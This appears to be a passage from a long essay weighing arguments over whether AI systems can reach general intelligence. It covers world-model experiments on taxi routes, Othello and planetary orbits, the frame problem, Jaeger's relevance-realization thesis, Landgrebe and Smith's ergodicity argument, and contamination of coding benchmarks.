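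*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues for stricter tests, using street routes as an example. If two routes lead to the same corner, a system with a correct map should allow the same onward journeys after both. If they lead to different corners, it should identify where the possible onward journeys differ. The paper applies these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, where the true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

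They made the directions in three ways. One set followed the shortest route, another the shortest route after random changes to the lengths of the streets, as if traffic had slowed some of them, and the last wandered at random. The network for the first set had 89 million parameters and the other two had 1.5 billion each. All three produced valid journeys at least 96 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the first network's journeys were the shortest possible. Probes could read off the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. The stricter tests and a test with detours gave very different results:

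| Training journeys | Same corner, same onward journeys | Valid journeys with no detours | With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | With a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the third network's journeys, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether a few errors could have caused this, they added errors at the same rate to correct journeys. The map reconstructed from those journeys looked much more like Manhattan.

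The test of onward journeys is strict, because a single disagreement about one later turn counts as a failure. The detour results are harder to dismiss. A driver who knows the city can still arrive after a wrong turn, but the first two networks usually failed to reach the destination when one turn in ten was changed.

The third network did much better at this, even though its map was also wrong. It had the most training data, which makes the comparison imperfect, but the second network was the same size, had 1.7 billion tokens of data, and did worst of the three. A more likely explanation than the amount of data is that efficient routes contain few examples of what happens after a wrong turn, whereas wandering routes contain many.

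Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello when they applied their tests to the networks from the earlier Othello study. The network trained on random games passed and could still finish a game when some of its moves were forced. Another, trained on championship games, failed at once under forced moves. Good players avoid most of the positions that a network would need to see to learn the rules fully.

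Language models gave similar results on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated the two sets as equivalent in only about a fifth of cases. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the puzzles had only three people and three seats.

### Orbits without gravity

Predicting where a planet will be doesn't require knowing why it moves. Kepler found that planets travel in ellipses, and his rules predicted their positions very well. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also covers falling apples, tides and spacecraft.

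In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network would get from the first kind of knowledge to the second. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.

They then gave the network a little further training on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. They reasoned that a network that had already learned about gravity would need only a few examples, but this network's predictions were poor. The experimenters ran a program on those predictions that searches for the simplest formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and one of them made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When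 a simple method made the predictions from the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

They also ran a smaller test on three leading models of mid-2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, although the puzzle has a short solution. The masses stay the same within one solar system, so multiplying any known force by the square of the planet's distance from the sun always gives the same number. Dividing that number by the square of the distance at any other position gives the missing force. The models' training data certainly covered Newton's law, so they lacked the ability to recognise that it applied. Nobody seems to have published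 a repeat of the test with the leading models of 2026.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the small network failed. The experimenters had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. Before training, the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones, so it had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds in its internal representation. Because the network didn't represent distances accurately, it couldn't find a law that depends on them.

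Making the network wider hardly helped, and the benefit of more data shrank as the data grew. Replacing the tokens with continuous coordinates solved this problem but caused small errors to build up as the network fed its predictions back in. Liu and colleagues then added noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong ones. With this change, predicting coordinates worked better than predicting tokens. This is some evidence against LeCun's second and third arguments, since the network was still predicting the data itself, one step at a time.

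They made one more change, limiting the network to the last few positions. A network that can consult a long stretch of an orbit can fit an ellipse to it and continue the curve, as Kepler did. If it has only the current position and the previous one, it needs something like this formula, where Δt is the time between observations:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

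The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The last term, which depends on the force, bends that line. When the window was short, Liu and colleagues found representations of Newton's force inside the network.

This shows that neither transformers nor prediction as such caused the failure. It also partly supports the sceptics, because a larger network would not have solved the problem, and the experimenters chose their changes knowing what they wanted the network to learn. A short window works for planets, whose next movement depends only on their present state, but it would leave a network unable to follow the plot of a novel.

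### From competence to a model

All these experiments look for a world model in a trained network. *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), instead uses what an agent can do to prove that it must have one.

Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent can observe. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always has at least two possible actions. The chance of each result depends only on the current state and the action, and these chances never change. Each goal the agent receives is a series of smaller goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then press the switch", or a choice between two such series. The number of smaller goals is the depth. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent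 could have.

Suppose a robot works in a building where a lift button responds with some unknown probability p. An experimenter can find out p from the robot's choices, without looking inside it:

1. She offers the robot a choice of two goals. It can turn left, then press the button N times and have it respond at most k times. Or it can turn right, then press the button N times and have it respond more than k times.
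2. She notes which way it turns, because this shows which result its behaviour treats as more likely.
3. She repeats the offer with different values of k, until she finds the point at which the robot changes from turning right to turning left.
4. She divides this k by N to get her estimate of p.

If the button responds 80 per cent of the time and N is 100, a perfect robot will switch at about k = 80. By asking similar questions about every action in every state, she can work out the probability of everything that might happen in the building.

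An imperfect robot will switch slightly too early or too late. One of the two results always has a chance of at least a half, so a competent robot never chooses one with a chance below (1 − δ)/2. But results far from the average are rare. By Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability, the share of responses differs from p by d or more with a chance of at most p(1 − p)/(Nd²). Putting the two together shows that the error in her estimate can't exceed

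√(2p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.06 when N is 100 and 0.006 when N is 10,000. N grows with the depth of the goals, so an agent that can handle deeper goals must contain a more accurate model. No such guarantee holds for an agent that pursues only immediate results. It can choose the better of two doors by knowing which is more likely to open, without knowing how likely either is to open.

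The theorem supports LeCun's premise that a generally capable agent needs to predict the consequences of its actions. It also makes his claim about language models easier to test. If an agent built on a language model can handle a wide enough range of long goals in such an environment, it has a predictive model, however it was trained.

However, "contains" here means only that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices, which would also be true of an enormous table listing the right choice for every goal. The theorem doesn't cover how to produce a competent agent, how much data it would take, or whether predicting text is a feasible way to do it. It also applies to an environment much simpler than the world. Landgrebe and Smith would deny that the chances of events in a human society are fixed, or that anyone could list its possible states.

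The taxi networks don't contradict the theorem, because they were competent at only one kind of goal. A network with a bad map can still follow an efficient route from one corner to another as long as nothing unexpected happens.

### Missing, unreliable or dependent on training

The Othello network had an ability that sequence predictors were supposed to lack, so at least some sequence predictors can have it. The taxi networks and the language models that tried the seating and force puzzles were unreliable, but calling them unreliable doesn't explain why training on random routes produced a more robust network than training on efficient ones, or why a short context window led to Newton's force and a long one to Kepler's ellipses. The best explanation is that networks learn as much about the world as their training task requires, and often no more.

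Vafa and colleagues found direct support for this when they trained several kinds of Othello network to output the whole board. The networks often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one, so predicting legal moves had never required the networks to distinguish such boards.

If this is right, a developer who wants a better world model should change what the system has to do. Reinforcement learning already does this to some extent, because an agent that tries to repair a program has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, much as the wandering network did. But such tasks cover software far better than physical settings such as kitchens. Nobody knows which tasks would force a network to learn how the world works in general, and this remains a difficulty for those who expect scaling to succeed. The experimenters could check what a network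 had learned about Manhattan or the solar system because they had the true map and the true law.

Most of the evidence also comes from small networks trained on a single kind of data, and the larger models tested date from 2025 or earlier. A current model that had trained on many detours and still failed to navigate around a closed street would be stronger evidence of a barrier.

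## Whether relevance and goals require a living body

A robot with a perfect model of a kitchen could predict the result of any action it took there. It would still have to choose which results to predict, because every action has endless consequences and hardly any of them matter. Some sceptics argue that nothing matters to a machine, so only a living thing can make this choice.

### The robot, the battery and the bomb

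In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Although the robot's memory includes this fact, its program never works out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb, and the robot blows up. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The designers program a third robot to separate the relevant side effects from the irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while this robot is still outside the room, ruling out thousands of irrelevant ones.

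AI researchers call this the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term in 1969 for a narrower difficulty. A programmer who describes the world in logic has to write down what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged, such as the colour of the walls. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could take nearly 100,000 extra statements. Logicians later found compact ways to state that everything stays the same unless an action changes it. But a robot programmed with this rule still has to pick out the few changes that matter.

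An agent can't check every possibility before it acts. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calculates that a game of 60 turns could go in 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, different ways. That is more than the number of particles in the universe. A chess program still beat the world champion in 1997 after looking at a minute fraction of the possibilities. But chess has fixed rules and a clear definition of winning, which most of life lacks, and these helped the programmers decide what the program should look at.

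### Rules and judgment

From the 1960s onwards, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that nobody could solve this problem by writing more rules. In one of his examples, a person betting on a horse race would normally consider the horse's age, its past results and the jockey. Occasionally, though, the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner decides the race. A programmer could add a rule about quarrels, but would then need another rule for when quarrels matter, and that rule would have exceptions too. Dreyfus concluded that people find what is relevant because their bodies, skills and concerns make some things stand out at once, not because they follow rules.

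This is a strong argument against programs made of hand-written rules, and such programs did largely fail in the way Dreyfus expected. It is weaker against neural networks. Training adjusts how strongly each part of the input affects the output, so the network doesn't need a further rule for when to apply its rules. Dreyfus accepted that networks avoided his original objection, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared much of a human's body, needs and upbringing.

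The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a related distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) between judgment and "reckoning", his term for the calculating, classifying and predicting that present systems do. For Smith, judgment also requires a commitment to getting the world right and taking responsibility for the result. An inventory program can keep adding and subtracting umbrellas correctly after the warehouse has burned down, while a storekeeper with judgment cares whether there are any umbrellas. Smith thought current methods would produce only better reckoning, but he did not argue that machines could never have judgment.

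With a camera in the warehouse, the program could correct its records too. Smith's distinction therefore limits what machines can do only if caring about the umbrellas leads the storekeeper to check things that a program that doesn't care about them would miss.

### From living cells to large worlds

Jaeger extends the argument to all algorithms, whether people write them or training produces them. He lists seven marks of general intelligence and says algorithms can have only the first three, which are reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. The other four are common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguous or ill-defined situations, and creating new representations of what one knows. His argument is roughly this:

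1. Organisms make and maintain themselves, which biologists call autopoiesis. In a cell, enzymes help build the cell's components, including more enzymes, and the membrane keeps conditions inside right for them to work.
2. Organisms therefore have a goal of their own, which is to stay alive. Algorithms have only the targets that people give them.
3. In organisms, the symbolic and the physical are inseparable. Genes are coded instructions for making enzymes, and enzymes read the genes. Engineers keep software separate from hardware, so a program can affect the world only through equipment that somebody else provides.
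4. Organisms live in a large world, where most problems are ill-defined and have to be found first. Algorithms live in a small world made up of their code, data and computing environment, where every problem is already well defined. (Jaeger takes these terms from the statistician Leonard Savage.)
5. What is relevant to a system depends on its own goals, and a system has to find out what is relevant only if it lives in a large world.
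6. Algorithms therefore cannot tell what matters, and cannot be generally intelligent.

The first step and the part of the third about cells are well-established biology. The second is partly a matter of definition. Jaeger counts an organism's tendency to keep itself going as a goal, and he doesn't count a target as a system's own if it originally came from people. Together with his definition of general intelligence, these choices rule out AGI without the other steps. The claim that algorithms exist in a small world is also a definition.

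The fifth step connects the biology with what machines can do, so a barrier to AGI in the performance sense depends on it. Jaeger is not entirely consistent about this step. He calls relevance a notoriously intractable problem for AI, but also says the problem doesn't exist for an algorithm, because a small world has only one frame. Dennett's first robot clearly had the problem. Perhaps Jaeger means that the designers have to solve it for the robot, but then we would have to test how well training lets them do that.

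### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue for the fifth step using affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an animal's surroundings let it do. A screwdriver, for example, can also open a paint tin, prop up a window or scrape mud off a boot. They argue that nobody can list all of an object's uses in advance, and that algorithms, including those that control robots, therefore can't discover and exploit new ones.

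Programs deal with new sentences all the time, even though nobody can list all the sentences of English. Similarly, a robot that has to open a paint tin can look for something thin and stiff enough to fit under the lid, without needing a list of uses for screwdrivers.

Roli and colleagues could reply that somebody had to decide to represent thinness and stiffness. One of their examples is a riddle about strings of digits and their values. Algebra gives no simple solution, but counting the closed loops in the printed digits does. 8096 has five loops, so its value is 5, while 1357 has none, so its value is 0. A program that represented digits only as quantities would never find this answer, but one that also received pictures of them might.

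Roboticists treat this as a problem of learning. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) describes robots that receive only raw sensory data and have to learn for themselves what objects allow them to do. It calls extracting objects and useful abstractions from those data an open challenge. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) separates what the surroundings physically allow from what an agent infers about them. A flat, stable chair can support a person whether or not anyone notices. On this view, animals, like robots, don't have a complete list of what their surroundings allow and have to work from limited evidence.

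### Relevance realization

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) give the fullest defence of the fifth step in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. "Relevance realization" is their name for finding what matters in a situation and so turning an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. They argue that no algorithm can fully capture this process, because nobody can specify in advance which features might matter, and relevant features have nothing in common across all situations. A programmer who treats the task as a search must first decide where to search, which is another problem of the same kind. Rules of thumb don't help, because one has to recognise the type of situation before choosing a rule.

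If this regress stopped every mechanism, it would stop organisms too. Jaeger and colleagues explain how the simplest organisms avoid it. A bacterium swims towards food and away from toxins without being aware of anything, through habits that evolved by trial and error over countless generations. It never has to decide where to search, because natural selection has already favoured a mechanism that responds to the right chemicals. Training a network can end the regress in much the same way. One objection is that developers choose what to train the network for, while nobody chose the bacterium's goals, but this concerns the origin of goals rather than the regress.

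Jaeger and colleagues raise the same objection to two computational accounts of relevance. In one, the brain balances competing strategies, such as trying something new and sticking with what works. In the other, it adjusts its attention based on how accurate its predictions are. The researchers find both accounts useful but object that both take the agent's goals for granted.

They also rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no algorithm can completely capture a system whose parts produce one another. If he was right, a computer could never fully simulate a brain, and a limit on all computers would not automatically apply to people. But Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can approximate such systems. An approximation can be good enough for a particular purpose, as a street map is for finding the station, so we would need to know whether what the simulation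 leaves out matters for any task.

### Whose goals they are

Suppose a court appoints a lawyer to defend a man she dislikes, and one of 3,000 emails proves he was abroad at the time of the crime. She didn't choose the goal of defending him, but it makes that email relevant, just as it would if she had volunteered. Relevance depends on what the goal is, and where the goal came from makes no difference here.

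A defender of Jaeger might answer that stated goals are always incomplete. "Clear your client" doesn't mention forging evidence, just as "fetch the battery" doesn't mention bombs. The lawyer fills the gaps from concerns that nobody had to write down. Heylighen agrees that listing all such concerns is impossible, and compares attempts to do so to the wish of King Midas, who asked for gold and forgot he would still need to eat.

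Heylighen also agrees with Jaeger that values originally come from self-maintenance, and that language models have no goals of their own. But he thinks the models avoid the frame problem. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. A model doesn't compare them all, because it has learned from human writing which next step is plausible, and people tend to write about what they think matters. He thinks learning from human writing also gives the models many of the values that a goal leaves out.

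Heylighen supports this with an explanation rather than an experiment. What people usually mention is also a poor guide to unusual cases, as when models missed the dog's fifth leg. But his position shows that someone can accept most of Jaeger's biology without accepting that machines can't tell what matters.

Whether a system has goals, and whether they are its own, may depend on an observer's choices. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to them. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions. Unless the observer adopts a principle that excludes such cases, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could count as having that as its goal, and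 a rock could count as having the goal of rolling downhill. The observer also chooses the system's boundary. If she counts only a trained network as the system, its goals came from outside, but if she includes the process that trained it, they came partly from inside.

Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal proof for later work. Jaeger can reply that a cell builds its own membrane, so its boundary is more than an observer's choice. This is a good reply about cells, but where anyone draws an agent's boundary doesn't affect whether it finds the right email.

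### What staying alive explains

An animal can't tell which berries are poisonous just from having a goal such as staying alive. To explain how it avoids them, Heylighen uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of vicarious selectors, mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. These mechanisms make mistakes, since some sweet fruit is poisonous, but evolution adds other mechanisms that correct many of those mistakes. Heylighen considers reinforcement learning a form of the same trial and error.

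The need to stay alive explains why anything is good or bad for the animal, while selection and learning explain how it tells which is which. Self-maintenance is not enough for finding what matters, since an oak maintains itself just as the lawyer does but can't pick out the relevant emails. To show that self-maintenance is necessary, a sceptic would need a task on which systems do worse because they lack it.

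### Sensors, tools and small worlds

Jaeger doesn't think a robot body would take a program out of its small world, because the program would receive only what its sensors encode. A camera does turn every scene into numbers in a fixed format, but input in a fixed format can still present poorly defined problems. For example, the email "Please sort out my late mother's affairs" uses an alphabet of 26 letters, but an agent that receives it may have to find out whether there is a will, which bills are unpaid and who is looking after her cat.

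Jaeger also thinks it matters that organisms grow their own senses, while engineers supply a robot's. But engineers also design cochlear implants, which turn sound into pulses on a small number of electrodes, and someone who hears through an implant lives in the same large world as everyone else. Jaeger could reply that the rest of that person's body is alive, but that would mean the robot's engineered senses are not what confines it to a small world.

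He also says that an algorithm has access to its entire world, so nothing in it is hidden. This is true of a chess program, but an agent with a web browser has seen almost none of the web, and what it finds there may be ambiguous or misleading, which is how Jaeger describes a large world. The agent does live in a small world if that just means running on a computer, but we can't infer from this that it will fail at anything. If living in a small world means having only well-defined problems, the email about the mother's affairs is a counterexample.

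### Looking for Dracula's victims

Researchers at the University of Washington have used relevance realization as a guide to building AI systems, although Jaeger and colleagues say no algorithm can fully capture it. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) describes R3Con, a program that helps a language model answer questions about document collections too large for its context.

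They illustrate the difficulty with *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. The task is to name everyone Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay. One cutting reports an unidentified corpse tied to the helm of a ship, which seems to have nothing to do with the question. But the ship's log ends with the captain's plan to tie his hands to the wheel. It also describes a tall, thin stranger on board, and another document describes Dracula in the same way. R3Con works in three phases:

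1. The model summarises what each document contributes to the question. It then reads every document again together with the summaries of all the others, but without its own earlier summary of that document, so that it can interpret the document afresh. On the second reading, it can recognise the corpse as the captain.
2. The model designs a structure for the information, such as a table of deaths with their causes and the evidence for them, and fills it in from the original documents.
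3. An agent that can write and run programs uses the summaries and the structure to answer the question.

R3Con found all 13 victims, while nine rival systems all failed. Theologitis and colleagues then compared the systems on two benchmarks, CorpusQA, whose questions draw on hundreds of documents, and Loong, which tests several kinds of reasoning. Nearly all of them used the same fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The researchers also tried R3Con without each of its first two phases:

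| System | Correct on CorpusQA | Correct on Loong |
|---|---|---|
| R3Con | 70.6% | 37.4% |
| R3Con without the search for relevance | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| R3Con without the structure | 63.2% | 33.0% |
| Best of the nine rivals | 50.8% | 29.0% |

The search for relevance made the largest difference, so an explicit procedure for finding what matters can be very useful even if it captures only part of what organisms do.

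They also gave the CorpusQA documents to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the much more powerful Claude Sonnet 5. It scored 70 per cent and cost $1,625 to run, while R3Con scored 71 per cent and cost $439. A one-point lead is weak evidence of which is more accurate, especially as another language model marked the answers. For Jaeger's argument, it is more interesting that Claude Code did about as well without a special procedure for finding what was relevant.

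These tests cover only part of the claim, though. Every question came with a goal, and people had already collected the documents, so the tests didn't measure whether R3Con could find questions worth asking. R3Con also got most of the Loong questions wrong.

### Telling mimicry from the real thing

Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm can mimic relevance realization, but say this is not the same as having it. *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), an episode of the Brain Inspired podcast about brains and AI, describes the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

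If the mimicry could be perfect, the difference would not limit what machines can do, just as it doesn't in Searle's Chinese room. But Jaeger also makes the testable prediction that algorithms can't compete with people at choosing goals, using common sense in context, handling ill-defined problems or changing their frame of reference.

An experimenter could, for example, put an AI agent in charge of a small hotel for a year, and a human manager in charge of a similar one. Both would have the same powers and be told to run the hotel well, but not what problems to look for. Afterwards, judges who didn't know which was which would examine what each had noticed, such as that regular guests had stopped coming or that a supplier was about to go bankrupt. If Jaeger is right, the agent should keep missing problems that good managers notice, even with better sensors, memory and training.

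The experimenter could also change the goal partway through. If the owner decides to close the hotel in a month, worn carpets stop mattering and unpaid wages matter more. An agent that only repeated what hotel managers usually write about would still treat the carpets as important.

The closest existing evidence is about how well AI does research. Heylighen cites early findings by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that AI agents do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. Jaeger would expect this gap, but finding it at one point in time doesn't show that it will last or that lacking a living body causes it.

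Testing the role of self-maintenance would require two agents that differed only in that one had to obtain its own power and repairs. If having something at stake helps a system see what matters, that agent should also notice more about the guests. Jaeger would probably object that a machine that charges its own battery is still far from making itself. If he is right, a proper test may have to wait for an agent made in a biological laboratory, where he expects any AGI to originate.

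## Whether past data can prepare a system for a changing world

A hotel that does well this year may fail next year because a new airport changes who visits the town or a new law changes whom the manager can hire. Landgrebe and Smith base their case against AGI on changes like these. They first made the case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025) and defended it against critics in their October 2026 paper.

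They distinguish complex systems from what they call logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. People and societies are both complex systems. They argue that nobody can obtain an adequate model of such systems, and the formal part of their argument depends on a property called ergodicity.

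### Averages over time and across histories

A process is ergodic if the long-run average along one history equals the average over all possible histories. For a quantity X(t) that changes over time, this means

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate an ergodic process with a bottle of water at rest. Over a long enough period, a single molecule spends half its time in the top half of the bottle, and at any moment half of all the molecules are there. A process is non-ergodic if its long-run average doesn't exist or depends on which history the process follows.

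Their second example comes from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But someone who plays for a long time gets about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her typical factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, so she loses about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, the average after a hundred rounds is about £13,000, but a gambler with fifty heads and fifty tails has 52p. Only about 14 per cent of gamblers finish with more than £100.

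The gambler can still do well if she stakes less. Suppose she bets a quarter of her wealth each round and keeps the rest in her pocket. Heads now multiplies her total by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, so her typical factor is √(1.125 × 0.9), or about 1.006. After a hundred rounds she typically has £186. The process is still non-ergodic, since the average factor is 1.0125, but she has a correct model of it and profits from it. A quarter is in fact the best share to stake. She can find it by choosing the share f that makes this as large as possible:

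½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

This is the average logarithm of her growth factor, which does converge along a single history. If she didn't know how often the coin came up heads, she could estimate that from past rounds.

Landgrebe and Smith don't consider smaller stakes, but they say that the gamble "does not generalise to real complex systems", which lack recurrent patterns. The gamble is certainly very simple, because its rules never change. But if a non-ergodic process can be this easy to model, non-ergodicity isn't what makes people and societies hard to model. The lack of recurrent patterns would have to explain the difficulty, and that lack needs separate evidence. They also count all of inanimate nature as complex and non-ergodic, yet astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. They accept that partial models of complex systems exist, so they have to show that no partial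 model could ever be good enough for the work people do.

### What a guarantee covers

Their link between ergodicity and AI comes from the theory of machine learning. A developer adjusts a model f to make its average error on n examples small:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the model's output for the input xᵢ is from the right answer yᵢ. The average is called the empirical risk. The developer cares more about the true risk, which is the expected error on future cases. Statistical theory can guarantee that the two are close only under certain conditions, mainly that future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. A bus company might predict passenger numbers very accurately from ten years of ticket sales and then be badly wrong in the week after the town's main factory closes.

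Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so a system in use will always encounter cases that its training data did not cover. They conclude that nobody can sample human behaviour adequately, and that no machine trained on such samples can be generally intelligent.

Non-ergodicity and distribution shift can each occur without the other. Suppose someone picks at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, then tosses the same coin every day. The process is non-ergodic because any single history is all heads or all tails, even though half the tosses are heads when averaged over all possible histories. Yet nothing changes from day to day, and one toss is enough to predict all the others. Seasonal weather, on the other hand, can be ergodic, with averages that settle down over many years, but a forecasting program trained only on July will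 do badly in January.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is serious even without the term, because new things keep happening that no record contains. For example, no past tax return applies a new tax law. But the law is written in ordinary language and uses ordinary arithmetic, so a system that can read and calculate may be able to apply it on the day it is passed. To cope with a new situation, a system needs some regularities to carry over from its training, and these can be much more general than the situations themselves. Landgrebe and Smith have not proved that such regularities will sometimes be missing, though no theorem guarantees that they will always be there.

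They do show that good performance in the past doesn't guarantee good performance in the future. That makes it sensible to test a system again, but it is far from proving that the system will fail.

The same reasoning applies to people, who have only a finite past to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and say this is what they mean by intelligence. But evolution, childhood and years of work have prepared an adult's brain. If it copes with new situations anyway, then a finite past is enough for at least one physical system, and they have to explain why it could never be enough for a machine. They answer that no mathematics can capture how the brain does it. Even if they are right, engineers may not need to capture it, just as a satnav can plan a route across London without modelling a taxi driver's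 brain.

### Simulating a brain

Some defenders of AGI reply that engineers could model the brain if they had to, because it is a physical object and computers can simulate physical objects. The second claim comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed in 1985 that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. It is now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, because it extends an older thesis of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing about procedures that a person could carry out step by step. As Landgrebe and Smith reconstruct it, the argument goes like this:

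1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) turns the present state of a closed system into its state after a time t. H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energy of the system and how its parts interact.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as precisely as anyone likes.
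4. Nothing therefore rules out, in principle, a computer that does what a brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is only a conjecture, and that physics has very incomplete models of nature outside idealised settings. Nobody has proved the principle, but it might still be true, and they are the ones claiming to show that AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith's best objection is that simulating a brain would require the Hamiltonian and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. No one has such a model or any way to measure the starting state. This seems to rule out copying a particular person's brain particle by particle, but it doesn't show that a simulation has to be that detailed or start from an exact state. A weather simulation that starts from slightly wrong measurements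 soon gets the rain on a given day wrong, but it still produces realistic weather. Similarly, a slightly wrong simulation of a brain might still think, even if its thoughts differed from the original's. Landgrebe and Smith call the problem "in-practice unobtainability", which is a weaker claim than mathematical impossibility.

They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and so couldn't predict an open environment. But real brains can't predict one either. If a computer simulated an accountant exactly and connected her to a keyboard and a screen, she would do the accounts as well as the original, though neither would know next year's tax law.

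But the simulation argument gives little support to those who expect scaling to succeed. It implies that a suitable program exists, but gives no reason to think that training a network on text and tasks will find it. Landgrebe and Smith rightly make the same point about the universal approximation theorems, which prove that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. These theorems don't show that training will find the right parameters, and they assume that the function to be approximated is fixed.

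### What the coding tests measured

Defenders of AGI also point to test scores, which have risen quickly. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the tests are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from software projects on GitHub. A system has to change a project's code so that it passes the project's own tests. By February 2026, leading systems were scoring near 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked. That month, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the results. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, presumably because the solutions were in their training data.

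These faults push the score in opposite directions, since memorized solutions raise it and tests that reject correct solutions lower it. The auditors also chose problems that the model tended to fail, so flaws may be less common in the rest of the set. The audit is a good reason to distrust the score, but it doesn't show whether the score was too high, or by how much.

Landgrebe and Smith then turn to SWE-bench Pro, which uses private code to make memorising harder. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith caution that some of the gap comes from longer and harder tasks. But in July 2026 OpenAI reported that scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It also estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, so the 80.3 per cent isn't a reliable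 measure of how many problems a system really solved. The tasks were presumably just as broken when the models scored 23 per cent, though, so they don't explain the rise. Leaked solutions could explain part of it.

Landgrebe and Smith find similar problems with other tests. When researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice tests, some models could guess them, which suggests that the models had seen the questions before. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. The general problem is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Landgrebe and Smith conclude only that bad tests weaken the evidence for general intelligence.

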